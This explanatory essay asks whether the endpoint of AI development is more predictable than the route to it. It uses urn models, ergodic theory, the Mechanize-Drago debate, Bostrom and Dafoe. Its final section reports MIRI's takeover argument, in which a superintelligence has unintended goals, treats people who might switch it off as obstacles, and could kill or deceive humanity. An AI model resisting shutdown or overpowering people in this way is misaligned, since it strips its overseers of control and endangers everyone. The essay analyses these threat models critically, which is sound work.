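# Fixed outcomes and open routes in forecasts of AI take-off

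## What it means for an outcome to be fixed and a route to be open

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) address where the technology will end up and how it will get there. Many forecasters think the outcome is easier to predict than the route. They might be nearly certain that AI will one day do most of the work people now do at a desk, but still decline to guess which company will build it, in which year, or with what design. Similarly, anyone can predict that a marble released on the rim of a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, without knowing its path. The outcome is harder to predict for a marble on the ridge of a roof, because a slight breeze at the top can determine which gutter it lands in. People disagree about which of these cases AI development resembles, and in which respects.

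Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the route is the order, timing, actors and designs by which AI reaches an endpoint. To measure how far along the route a system is, forecasters often use effective compute, which is the computation used to train the system multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and better software needs only a third as much computation for the same result, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Two developers can take different routes to the same increase, one mostly by buying chips and the other mostly by finding better algorithms.

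The word "end" can mean either the capability endpoint or the control outcome. The capability endpoint is the level of ability AI eventually reaches, whoever builds it. The control outcome is who or what holds power once AI has reached that level, which could be elected governments, a single state, the owners of one company, the AI systems themselves, or some mixture. Superintelligence could arrive in the same year, with the same abilities, and either have operators who answer to courts and parliaments or be commanded by a dozen people who answer to nobody. A forecaster who predicted only the capability endpoint would be right in both cases but would have said nothing about the difference most people would care about. Evidence for one kind of end is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

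### History can matter every day and not in the end

The most useful vocabulary here comes from outside AI. In *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2005) treats a process as a series of outcomes, one per period, with a rule that produces the next outcome from the history so far. He writes this as *x*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ is the history up to time *t*. *G* may give a definite outcome or only the probabilities of different outcomes.

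A process is outcome dependent, in Page's terms, if what happens in a period depends on past outcomes or on the date. It is equilibrium dependent if the long-run distribution over outcomes depends on past outcomes. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence. For example, if the past decides which technology everybody uses in the long run, it must also affect which technology people pick in the years that make up the long run. The converse doesn't hold, because past outcomes can affect what happens in every period without changing the long-run distribution.

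Page illustrates this with the settlement of the American West. He supposes that continental expansion was unstoppable, as the politicians who spoke of "manifest destiny" in the 1840s implied. Even so, which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, and the course of expansion depended on whether farmers, ranchers or trappers led the way. The eventual result may not have depended on any of this. He suggests that California would probably be the most populous state even if gold had not been found at Sutter's Mill. This supposition can't be tested, but it has the same form as the claim about AI.

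He also warns that people who say history matters usually mean that it changes the long run, while their evidence often shows only that one event led to the next. Suppose a historian proves that a leading AI laboratory exists because of a quarrel at another one. That would establish outcome dependence, but the documents about the quarrel would not show whether the world would have ended up with different AI if it had never happened.

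Systems theorists have an older term, equifinality, for reaching the same end by many routes. The biologist Hans Driesch coined it, and Ludwig von Bertalanffy later applied it to open systems in general. Equifinality does not mean that every route leads to that end. A forecaster who lists five ways to reach superintelligence has not ruled out another route that leads somewhere else.

### Two urns

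Two toy processes make Page's distinction exact. Both begin with an urn holding one maroon ball and one brown ball. In each round, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another. The processes differ only in the colour of the added ball.

The Pólya urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown, and each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same colour. If the first draw is maroon, the chance of maroon on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second maroon it is 3/4. The share of maroon eventually settles down. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) states that, from this starting mix, the final share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it is as likely to fall between 10 and 20 per cent as between 45 and 55.

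The share settles because each new ball makes up a smaller fraction of the urn than the one before. The first draw moves the share by about seventeen percentage points, the thousandth by less than a tenth of a point. Chance results in the early draws therefore have a lasting effect. If the first ball drawn is maroon, the expected final share of maroon rises from a half to two thirds. The final share also depends on how many balls the urn starts with. If it starts with ten of each colour, the final share tends to be much closer to one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 by the formula in Pemantle's survey, against 0.29 when it starts with one of each.

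The order of draws does not matter in the Pólya urn. Drawing three maroons and then a brown has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. Drawing a brown and then three maroons has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20, and both sequences leave the same balls in the urn. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", and reserves "path dependence" for cases where order also matters. The Pólya urn is therefore the wrong model for the many claims about AI that concern order, such as whether reliable methods of controlling AI systems arrive before or after the systems that need them.

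In the balancing urn, the added ball has the opposite colour to the one drawn. After a first maroon, the urn holds one maroon and two browns, and the chance of drawing another maroon falls to 1/3. If the urn reaches 60 per cent maroon, the next draw has a 60 per cent chance of adding a brown, so the share of maroon will probably fall. If the share of maroon is *x* and the urn holds *N* balls, the expected change in that share in the next round is (1 − 2*x*)/(*N* + 1), which is negative above one half, positive below it and zero only at one half itself. (In the Pólya urn the expected change is zero at every share, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall.) The share in the balancing urn always tends to one half, whatever the earlier draws were, even though they affect the chances at each later draw.

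Most real processes presumably contain both reinforcement and correction. Success attracts money and talent, which reinforces a lead, while rivals copy and regulators intervene, which corrects it. Mathematicians have studied such mixtures. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the drawn colour and some of the other. Pemantle notes that the share of each colour still tends to one half even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. In *Friedman vs. Pólya*, Alves and Rosales (2025) study an urn that follows Friedman's rule with probability *p* in each round and Pólya's rule otherwise. They proved that the share still tends to one half for every *p* above zero.

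Even a trace of correction eventually outweighs any amount of reinforcement, which supports the case for fixed outcomes, but the simulations in the same paper show how long this can take. Alves and Rosales set *p* at 0.05 and compared the spread of results after two thousand draws and after twenty million. The shares gathered around one half very slowly. Under their rule, if the first draw leaves two maroons against one brown, the expected lead, as a share of the urn, is still about half its original size after two thousand draws and more than a fifth after twenty million. So a forecaster who argues that competition will eventually erode some company's early advantage in AI needs to say how fast, because even if the claim is true, the erosion may be too slow to matter to anyone alive today.

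### When history can decide the end

The rule governing the AI industry is not stated in advance, as it is for an urn, so it would help to have a set of conditions to look for. The ergodic theorem, a result about processes that move between states by chance, provides one.

The teaching chapter *Markov Processes* explains the theorem using moods. Of the people who are happy today, 90 per cent will be happy tomorrow and 10 per cent will be sad. Of those who are sad today, 30 per cent will be happy tomorrow and 70 per cent will still be sad. If 50 people out of 100 are happy at the start, the number of happy people on the following days is 60, 66, about 70 and about 72. If all 100 are happy at the start, the number is 90, 84, about 80 and about 78. Both series approach 75, where 7.5 people a day move in each direction and the total stops changing. Making everyone happy on one day would therefore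 change the next day's total but not the long-run total.

In general, a process of this kind settles to a single long-run distribution, whatever its starting point and whatever happened on the way, provided that it has a finite number of possible states, that the odds of moving between them stay the same, and that some series of steps leads from any state to any other. (The chapter adds a technical condition, that the process does not go round in a fixed cycle.) Page draws the consequence. Anyone who claims that history decides the end has to show that at least one of the conditions fails, which gives a checklist:

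1. Do the rules change along the way? An event that merely moves the process into a different state will fade. An event that alters the odds of all later steps may not. A laboratory that gains a six-month lead has changed the state. AI that takes over the work of AI research has perhaps changed the odds, because the process that improves AI then runs differently.
2. Is the number of possible states unlimited? Page adds that a merely huge number can have much the same effect in practice, since the long-run distribution then reveals less than the recent past does. The possible combinations of AI designs, owners and laws are certainly very many.
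3. Are there steps with no way back? A state that is very hard to leave once entered is a lock-in. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a government that could use AI to make itself permanent would be another.

The last item is harder to establish than it looks. Page says one must strictly show that no path at all leads from one state to some other state, so showing that a state is very hard to leave is not enough. A dictatorship with a tiny yearly chance of collapse still satisfies the theorem's condition, though it could outlast everyone who lives under it, as with the slow urn of Alves and Rosales. For most practical purposes, a state that lasts a thousand years can be called a lock-in.

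Even when a condition fails, the outcome may not depend on history. The balancing urn can hold any number of balls, so it has unlimited possible states, yet it has only one possible outcome. A sceptic can use the checklist to find where history might affect the outcome, but not to settle whether it does.

Increasing returns, which a technology has if it becomes more attractive the more people use it, became the standard explanation of lock-in through the economist Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies. Page uses further urn models to show that increasing returns are also neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium dependence. In one of them, drawing either colour raises the chance of drawing that colour again, but drawing brown adds so many more brown balls that brown takes over the urn every time. As a real-world example, he writes that petrol, steam and electric cars all had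 increasing returns around 1900, but that petrol's were so much larger that it would win in a million reruns of history. He doesn't demonstrate this, and a reader can doubt it but still accept that when one option has a big enough advantage, self-reinforcement speeds up a win it would have had anyway.

This reasoning is harder to apply to an event that happens only once. In the mood example, the head count settles at 75 out of 100, but each person keeps switching between happy and sad. AI development is more like one person than the crowd. Even if someone proved that the long-run odds of some control outcome were three to one, which would count as a unique equilibrium in Page's sense, the actual result would still be open.

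*Markov Processes* also has a larger example, drawn from the ratings of Freedom House, an organisation that classes countries as free, partly free or not free. The proportion of free countries rose by about twenty percentage points over thirty-five years. If that rise continued in a straight line, nearly eight countries in nine would be free by 2080. But countries also slip back. The chapter estimates rough odds of a country moving between the classes in any five years. Applied to the 1975 figures, these odds give 48 per cent free in 2010, close to the actual 46. If the odds never change, the proportion levels off at 62.5 per cent. The same record thus supports two quite different endpoints, depending on whether one extends the line or the odds. The chapter does not present 62.5 per cent as certain either, since the odds could change.

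### How coarse is the end?

Whether an outcome is fixed depends largely on how specifically it is described. The standard historical example is the First World War. An article from the American Historical Association describes the view that Gavrilo Princip, who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, triggered the war but was not its real cause, so another trigger might have led to the same outcome. This is plausible if the outcome is "a war between the European powers", but not if it is "a war that began in the summer of 1914 after a murder in Sarajevo". The article also distinguishes the deterministic claim that the war would have happened anyway from a probabilistic claim, which leaves room for contingency.

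Ben-Menahem's *Historical contingency* (1997) treats contingency as a matter of degree. An event is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. Bakaiev, in a thesis on historical determinism, connects the specificity of an event's description with overdetermination, where an event has more causes than it needed. On both accounts, it makes little sense to ask whether "the arrival of advanced AI" is fixed without first saying what would count as the same arrival.

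Descriptions of an AI outcome range from "AI that can do most work exists at some point" to "this firm built it in this year". Each added detail can only lower the probability. *AI 2027*, a scenario that narrates the coming years almost month by month, could be wrong about nearly every detail and still be right about the broad outcome. At the other extreme, "AI will be very important" is almost certain but doesn't help a government decide what to do. A claim that an outcome is fixed therefore needs a description broad enough to be believable and specific enough to change somebody's plans if true.

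A claim that an outcome is fixed also needs to specify in what sense. An outcome is fixed in kind if the plausible routes all lead to the same sort of thing, such as AI that can do most work. It is fixed in date if they also get there at about the same time. It is fixed in consequences if what follows is the same whichever route the world took. An outcome can easily be fixed in one sense but not another. In Alves and Rosales's urn, the outcome is fixed in kind, but its date would be hard to predict. A thirty-year delay might not change what AI can eventually do, yet might completely change the consequences if laws and safety methods improved in the meantime. Most of what people mean by the control outcome falls under consequences.

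The Pólya urn shows how one process can fix one feature of its outcome and leave another open. After a thousand draws, the urn holds 1,002 balls in every run, but the share of maroon balls can be almost anything. Capability might be like the count and control like the share. The urn shows only that this view of AI is coherent, and is not evidence that it is true.

A route can be open because events could really go either way, or merely because the forecaster lacks the facts. Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, collects eight distinct uses of the word "contingent", including chance, free will, chaos and unpredictability, and finds that scholars regularly conflate them. In one of his examples, a hunter with excellent aim misses because a breeze has pushed a branch into the bullet's path. The miss is an accident to the hunter, but not to somebody with full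 knowledge of the wind and the tree.

Forecasters may be able to predict an outcome that isn't fixed, or be unsure about a route that isn't open. Saying that the end is easier to predict than the route describes what forecasters know, while saying that the end is fixed means that it would happen even if people acted differently. An end can be very predictable simply because the people who could prevent it are unlikely to do so, and it would be a mistake to tell them on that basis that they can't.

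## Arguments that transformative AI will be built on any route

Some writers argue that the arrival of advanced AI is fixed as well as predictable, because somebody will build it whatever anyone now decides. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a recent and unusually blunt version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They gain if readers believe them, which is a reason to check the argument closely but not to reject it.

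### The argument from Mechanize

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers across the stream, but the barriers only delay the water. The argument behind the image has four premises:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, somebody soon makes the next one.
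3. Nobody can permanently withhold a technology that has no good substitute and gives its users a quick, overwhelming advantage.
4. AI that does whole jobs without human help is such a technology.

They conclude that somebody will build AI that can do virtually every human job, and that the only choice left is whether to speed this up or wait for others to build it.

To show that invention follows quickly once it becomes possible, proponents cite independent inventors who made the same thing at the same time, similarities between isolated civilisations, and one case from AI, GPT-4. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computation to train a language model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, a short gap, but the supply of chips also depended on how many people had chosen to buy them.

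*Technocalvinism*, Drago's rebuttal, stresses the choices AI developers made. It appeared as a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, which funds technologists. Drago also has a commercial interest as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work for individual people instead of replacing them. He points out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks decisions like these brought general AI decades closer. His evidence is that experts' forecasts have shortened, but this shows only that experts changed their minds, not what would have happened if those decisions had been different. Even if he is right, he has shown that the date was open, and AI could still end up with the same capabilities.

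The claim about withholding technology rests on past attempts to control it. Barnett and colleagues say societies could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also heat homes, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read encrypted messages. These efforts failed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as an exception so far, but say its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear.

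Encryption and machine designs were easy to copy, so they are a good guide to what happens when somebody leaks a finished AI model. They are a worse guide to whether governments could stop a company from training a new one, because training takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison for training, since they need rare materials and large plants. Most countries still don't have them, although no ban has eliminated them.

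Drago also objects that the essay begins by claiming that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously once conditions are right, but later says that only those with a decisive advantage are certain to arrive. He calls the position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up must have lacked a decisive advantage. A defender could avoid this by naming the decisive technologies in advance, as Barnett and colleagues do with AI. But they set no deadline, so no number of years without full automation would count against them.

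They support the premise about AI with the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner helps a worker, but every room still needs a worker in it. If a robot can clean a room by itself, a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. In their view, the same is true of virtually every job, so AI tools that assist people will only be a passing stage. The example assumes that the robot is good enough and cheap enough. They also assert that a machine could in principle do any task, but that leaves open how much it would cost.

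Drago thinks tools that assist people could stay competitive for a long time. They have more potential customers than full automation does, so their makers would get feedback sooner and costs would fall with experience, as they did for solar panels. He adds that the opportunity may pass, because the market for such tools will shrink if automation takes people's wages first. This would be equilibrium dependence in Page's sense, because an early lead would decide which kind of AI prevails in the long run. Drago admits he can't guarantee that his approach will work. Even if it did, somebody could later build AI that replaces workers, so his argument bears more on how people would live with AI than on what AI will eventually be able to do.

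### The same inventions in a different order

In the essay, Barnett and colleagues say people will eventually invent "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and in much the same way, whatever they choose now. If so, the route would be almost as fixed as the outcome, and the pace would be about the only thing anyone could change.

Inventions that depend on one another can still arrive in different orders. Suppose computer attacks improve through three inventions, each of which needs the one before, and computer defences improve through another three. If neither series needs anything from the other, the six inventions can arrive in twenty different orders. All twenty end with the same six inventions, but in half of them the defences are complete before the attacks. Drago makes the same point about older weapons: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields."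 Real attacks and defences are less separate than this, since defenders often learn from attacks, but any two lines of research that are partly independent leave some choice of order.

Governments can change economic incentives, so even if incentives favour one of the twenty orders, that order is not fixed. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on cost. Barnett and colleagues could reply that energy sources are substitutes for one another, so their theory allows a choice between them. That reply would preserve their claim about technologies nobody can withhold, but they would have to admit that the order of many other technologies is open.

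The evidence that everyone invents things in the same way has a similar weakness. Barnett and colleagues note that vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, separately evolved camera-like eyes with a lens and a retina. Drago answers that humans have two eyes and spiders have eight. Both are right, because they describe eyes at different levels of detail. Similarly, two AI systems could both do an accountant's job even if only one follows its owner's instructions.

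The dates of breakthroughs may be more constrained than their order. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained why in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. Researchers had the idea of training neural networks by gradient descent (adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors) long before it had much impact, and they seem to have had to wait for cheap computation. If they had missed the idea, computation would eventually have become so cheap that any PhD student could try it. So the breakthrough couldn't have come much earlier and was unlikely to come much later. Dafoe doesn't say how wide this window is, and a window of twenty years would still leave people a lot of choice.

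### The technological completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) makes a more careful claim, called the technological completion conjecture, which states that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture leaves open which machines people will use and when they will get them.

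Bostrom argues that present research priorities affect only how soon each capability arrives. If funders neglect one line of research, people may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. A project that would take a national budget today might be within a university's means in thirty years, and within a hobbyist's some time after that.

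He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might never develop some technology they could have developed, even though research continued. He also offers a weaker version, that people will obtain most of the important capabilities, for readers who find the idea plausible but doubt that it is strictly true.

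Applying the conjecture to AI also requires assuming that machines able to do most human work are possible. The usual argument is that human brains are physical systems and already do this work. That makes such machines very plausible physically, but it doesn't show that anyone can build them affordably.

Bostrom compares this kind of prediction to predicting a journey. It may be very hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. The second prediction assumes that she keeps travelling. Bostrom treats human extinction and the repeated collapse of civilisation as serious possibilities, and the conjecture does not apply in those cases.

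Bostrom also says that obtaining a capability doesn't settle what follows. The results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs around them, people's choices, and chance. People might not even use a capability they have. He thinks the kind of outcome may be fixed, while its date and consequences remain open. Someone can therefore fully accept his conjecture and still reject most of what Barnett and colleagues say about the route.

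### Competition as the driving force

Bostrom's conjecture is about what people could do, and doesn't explain why people who dislike a technology would end up using it. Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on whether humans control technological change, told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition makes them use it. Historians had objected that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything, and Dafoe replied that competition then "forces us through".

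The process begins when one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger. Other groups can ignore this for a while, but eventually the first group puts pressure on them, and they either adopt the technology too or lose resources to those who have. Wars are rare, but people anticipate the pressure and adapt before it comes. Dafoe compares these people to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel so they can find out that it fails without crashing a plane.

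Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot the technology. This lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships with heavy cannon, demanded that Japan open to trade, and promised to come back with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan did choose a different path, but could keep to it only while stronger countries left it alone.

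Japan's experience also shows when this kind of pressure is weak. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggests that the country escaped it for two centuries because it was an island and hard to invade. The pressure is strong when the advantage is large, those who have it can reach those who don't, and there is enough time for it to take effect. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but he thinks that fear of falling behind a rival country still moves governments to act. In AI, this fear seems likely to matter sooner than the advantage, since a government can start a programme because of what it thinks a rival might build.

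Competition can also favour changes that aren't good for most of the people involved. Dafoe says evidence suggests that the median person's health and welfare fell after farming spread and stayed low until the industrial revolution. Barnett and colleagues write that we should be glad of the move towards full automation, but competitive pressure alone is not a reason to welcome it.

### If rivals can coordinate

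The Tokugawa shoguns stopped the lords of Japan from competing in guns, but their arrangement broke down under pressure from outside. If all the countries able to build advanced AI agreed to hold back, no outside country could put the same pressure on them, at least at first. Japan's history is therefore good evidence that a country can't safely hold back alone forever, but weaker evidence that rivals can't hold back together.

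Whether countries can hold back from building advanced AI depends partly on what they expect to gain from it. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each value a world in which neither builds it at 3, building it alone at 4, both building it at 1, and watching the other build it alone at 0. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and each gets 1 when it could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and to escape it the countries need some way to punish one that cheats.

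Now suppose both countries believe that if either of them builds AI, there is a chance *p* of a disaster worth −10 to each. Building alone is then worth 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*. If *p* is above about 7 per cent, this is less than the 3 each gets if neither builds, so neither country wants to build as long as it trusts the other not to. But if either expects the other to build, it will build too, so they most need a way to check on each other. The danger deters both countries only if both governments believe the risk is that high. A country that puts *p* at 1 per cent will still want to race.

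An agreement is also more likely to be broken when more developers are able to build advanced AI. If each has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 3 per cent with three developers and 95 per cent with three hundred. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the falling price of computation makes late discovery unlikely, and it would also add to the number of developers. An agreement that covered only the largest projects would probably weaken with time unless it also limited the supply of chips or the publication of research.

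Coordination would affect Bostrom's conjecture differently, because the conjecture doesn't rely on rivalry. An agreement confined to AI would let the rest of science continue, so his condition would still hold and AI would keep getting easier to build. If people kept to the agreement forever despite this, the conjecture would be false, but it would survive if they gave up after sixty years, even though two generations would have lived without advanced AI.

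### Rare decisions

One reply to determinism is that a few decisions by a few people have mattered enormously. On 26 September 1983, a malfunction in the Soviet satellite warning system made it show five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The decision to retaliate belonged to his superiors, who might have launched a nuclear strike if he had reported a real attack. Critics argue that if history contains many moments like this, small differences add up and possible futures move further apart.

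The Petrov case is strong evidence against the view that civilisation's survival was guaranteed. Bostrom's conjecture depends on technological development continuing, and a large nuclear war could have stopped it, perhaps permanently. The case is much weaker evidence that continued research might never lead to advanced AI. Petrov could prevent a warning from going up the chain of command because he was the one on duty, but a researcher who refuses to build an AI system leaves other researchers free to build it. Preventing an invention requires everyone able to make it to refrain for as long as they are able to.

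Whether small differences add up also depends on whether anything corrects them, as with the two urns. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Germany and Japan recovered from the Second World War in less than a decade and returned roughly to their earlier paths of economic growth. Invention is corrected in a similar way, because when one person misses an idea, another can have it. But nothing corrects an extinction, and it isn't obvious what would correct the decision of a small group that had just gained control of superintelligence. Individual decisions could therefore matter far more for the control outcome than for the capability endpoint. Dafoe thinks claims of path dependence in technology are often overstated, but he also said that much depends on the character and ideas of a few people at pivotal moments, and gave this as a reason for going to work at DeepMind.

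### Whether it matters when and how

Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay or regulate a transformative technology, but claim that they can't forgo it entirely. Forgoing it entirely would mean never building it, which is a very demanding standard. Suppose a ban on some kind of AI has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year. It will fail eventually, but it will last fifty years on average and has a two in three chance of surviving the first twenty. That is long enough to give even a sixty-year-old good reason to care whether the ban exists.

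Barnett and colleagues can't get from "it will happen anyway" to "we should speed it up" without adding that sooner is better. They do add this, citing medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. But if an earlier arrival would save lives, then the date matters, and people can affect it. The date would also matter for any harm that an early arrival caused. Barnett and colleagues can't dismiss a delay as pointless while presenting a speed-up as beneficial, because both change the arrival date, only in opposite directions.

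If others would have built the technology on the same day without Mechanize, the company's work makes no difference, which also means it doesn't bring the cures any closer. If the company brings the date forward by a month, it is responsible for the good and bad effects of having the technology a month earlier. Drago goes further and says that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. This is too strong, because a person can believe that something will certainly happen and still want it to happen sooner.

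*Water Above the Ocean* is a more interesting reply because it accepts much of the determinism. It holds that how a society produces things largely shapes what kind of society it is. For example, farming with ploughs, which rewards physical strength, produced more patriarchal societies than farming with hoes. But the Amish still exist despite the incentives of the modern world, much as some water stays frozen in glaciers, in places for more than a million years, instead of flowing to the sea.

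The essay's best example is the end of British rule. The essay argues that Britain was too small to run its empire indefinitely, so the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. The United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, and India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and the displacement of millions. The legacies also differ, from America's unusually strong protection of free speech to India's border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The route mattered to an Indian family that lost its home, even if independence was coming either way. The four countries began from very different positions, so the comparison can't show how much any particular decision contributed, but it does show that people's lives can differ under the same kind of outcome.

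The same author thinks delay can do harm. On this view, keeping self-driving cars off the road would lead to more deaths, and stopping AI altogether could leave people exposed to a disaster that AI would have prevented. But a faster transition gives society less time to prepare. A year's delay is worthwhile if people use it to write better laws or find better ways to control AI, and if those gains outweigh the losses from waiting. If only the most careful developer stops, a less careful one may use the year to advance its own AI.

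Steering the order of inventions is also difficult. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that somebody could in principle have invented the seatbelt before the car, and that work on AI safety rests on a similar hope. But choosing between two paths requires finding two that are workable and foreseeing where each will lead, and he thinks both steps are hard. An investor who could reliably identify workable paths would get rich, and even experts struggle to foresee the direct effects of a technology, let alone the indirect ones. He also thinks choices matter most before people invest heavily in one path, because that investment makes the path harder to leave.

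Full automation could bring general prosperity or destitution, depending on who owned the machines and what governments did. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. Mechanize has since argued that most people would still live well, because governments would redistribute the wealth. *Water Above the Ocean* treats determinism as the reason for concern. It argues that if governments no longer depended on their citizens' work, citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness or on whatever power they still had.

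## Arguments over who or what is in control at the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that no human will be in control once superintelligence arrives. Their institute was warning about superintelligence before any of today's leading AI companies existed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, every person on Earth will die. They say this outcome is easier to predict than when or how superintelligence will arrive.

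### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their easy calls. A lottery player will almost certainly lose, though nobody can say which numbers they will pick or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will have melted ten minutes later, even if nobody can predict where each molecule will be. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an easy call as a prediction of the equilibrium that a system, like the marble in the bowl, will settle into whatever path it takes.

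It is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive, how it will be designed, or what steps it might take to defeat people. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know any of these. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page in their book's online supplement, gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. He warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have known that the first would be ready to test in six years, or which countries would own them in 1950. His example therefore supports predictions of what capabilities will eventually exist better than predictions of who ends up in control.

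Adler breaks the case for extinction into three claims:

1. Superintelligence built with today's techniques will have goals its makers did not intend.
2. It will achieve those goals best without thriving humans.
3. It will be able to kill everyone, even if people have taken reasonable precautions.

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that developers produce AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and have no reliable way to give a system a particular goal or check that it has that goal. The paper adds that, whatever goal a system has, people who might switch it off are an obstacle, and the resources they use could serve the goal instead. It also argues that there is no reason for AI to stop at human ability. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to far surpassing every human player in three days.

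MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upward of 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively. If this depends on all three claims, each must be about 97 per cent likely, given the ones before it. At 80 per cent each, the combined probability would be only 51 per cent. Adler is not certain of the argument either, but he thinks even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of everyone dying would be far too high. A government could therefore have good reason to act on the argument without accepting that extinction is an easy call.

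### What the chess analogy requires

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish is rated about 3,700, and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, that gap would give Stockfish theoretical odds of 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. A spectator who can't predict Stockfish's moves can still predict that it will win.

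For the same reasoning to work for AI and humanity, several things that are true of chess must also be true of the world:

1. The two sides are opponents. One chess player can win only if the other loses, whereas people and AI systems might both gain from working together.
2. There are only two sides. In reality there could be many AI systems with different goals, and many groups of people, some of them allied with AI.
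3. The stronger player tries to win. A program that only answered questions might be brilliant and have no plans of its own.
4. The weaker player's head start is not too large. A decent amateur can usually beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen.
5. Winning has a definite meaning. An AI system that owned most of the world's wealth would have won in one sense, but people might still be alive and comfortable.

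Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer on whether AI would try to win. According to Lawfare's review, they say the chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes advantage of openings. They don't mean that it has feelings. MIRI argues that long, difficult projects require the same persistence, so companies that train AI to complete them will also train it to keep going when something gets in its way. But MIRI accepts that this persistence would be good if the AI had good goals.

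The head start is harder to assess. People now control the factories, armies and power stations, which is a bigger advantage than an extra queen in chess, but they could hand over much of it before any conflict began. A superintelligence also wouldn't need to be better than people at everything to win. Stockfish misjudges some positions that a human can easily see are drawn, but it still beats every human. Quirk argues that readers tend to judge whether one particular method an AI could use in a conflict is plausible, when only one of many would have to work.

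Chess ratings also come from a huge number of games, whereas there is no record of conflicts between humanity and a more intelligent opponent. The prediction that an ice cube will melt is also better supported than predictions about AI, because physicists have a tested theory of heat and everyone has seen ice melt. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples show that some endpoints are easier to predict than the routes to them, but not all are. For example, it is much easier to predict who will govern a country next month than in fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to think that AI has a predictable endpoint, and the one they give is mostly about goals.

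### How training shapes goals

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, summarises this reasoning as follows. Developers can train AI only in situations where it can't cause a disaster. Once it is far more powerful, it will have options it never had in training, such as replacing people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. It could pursue a huge number of goals, and people would not survive most of them, so we should expect AI to be bad for us.

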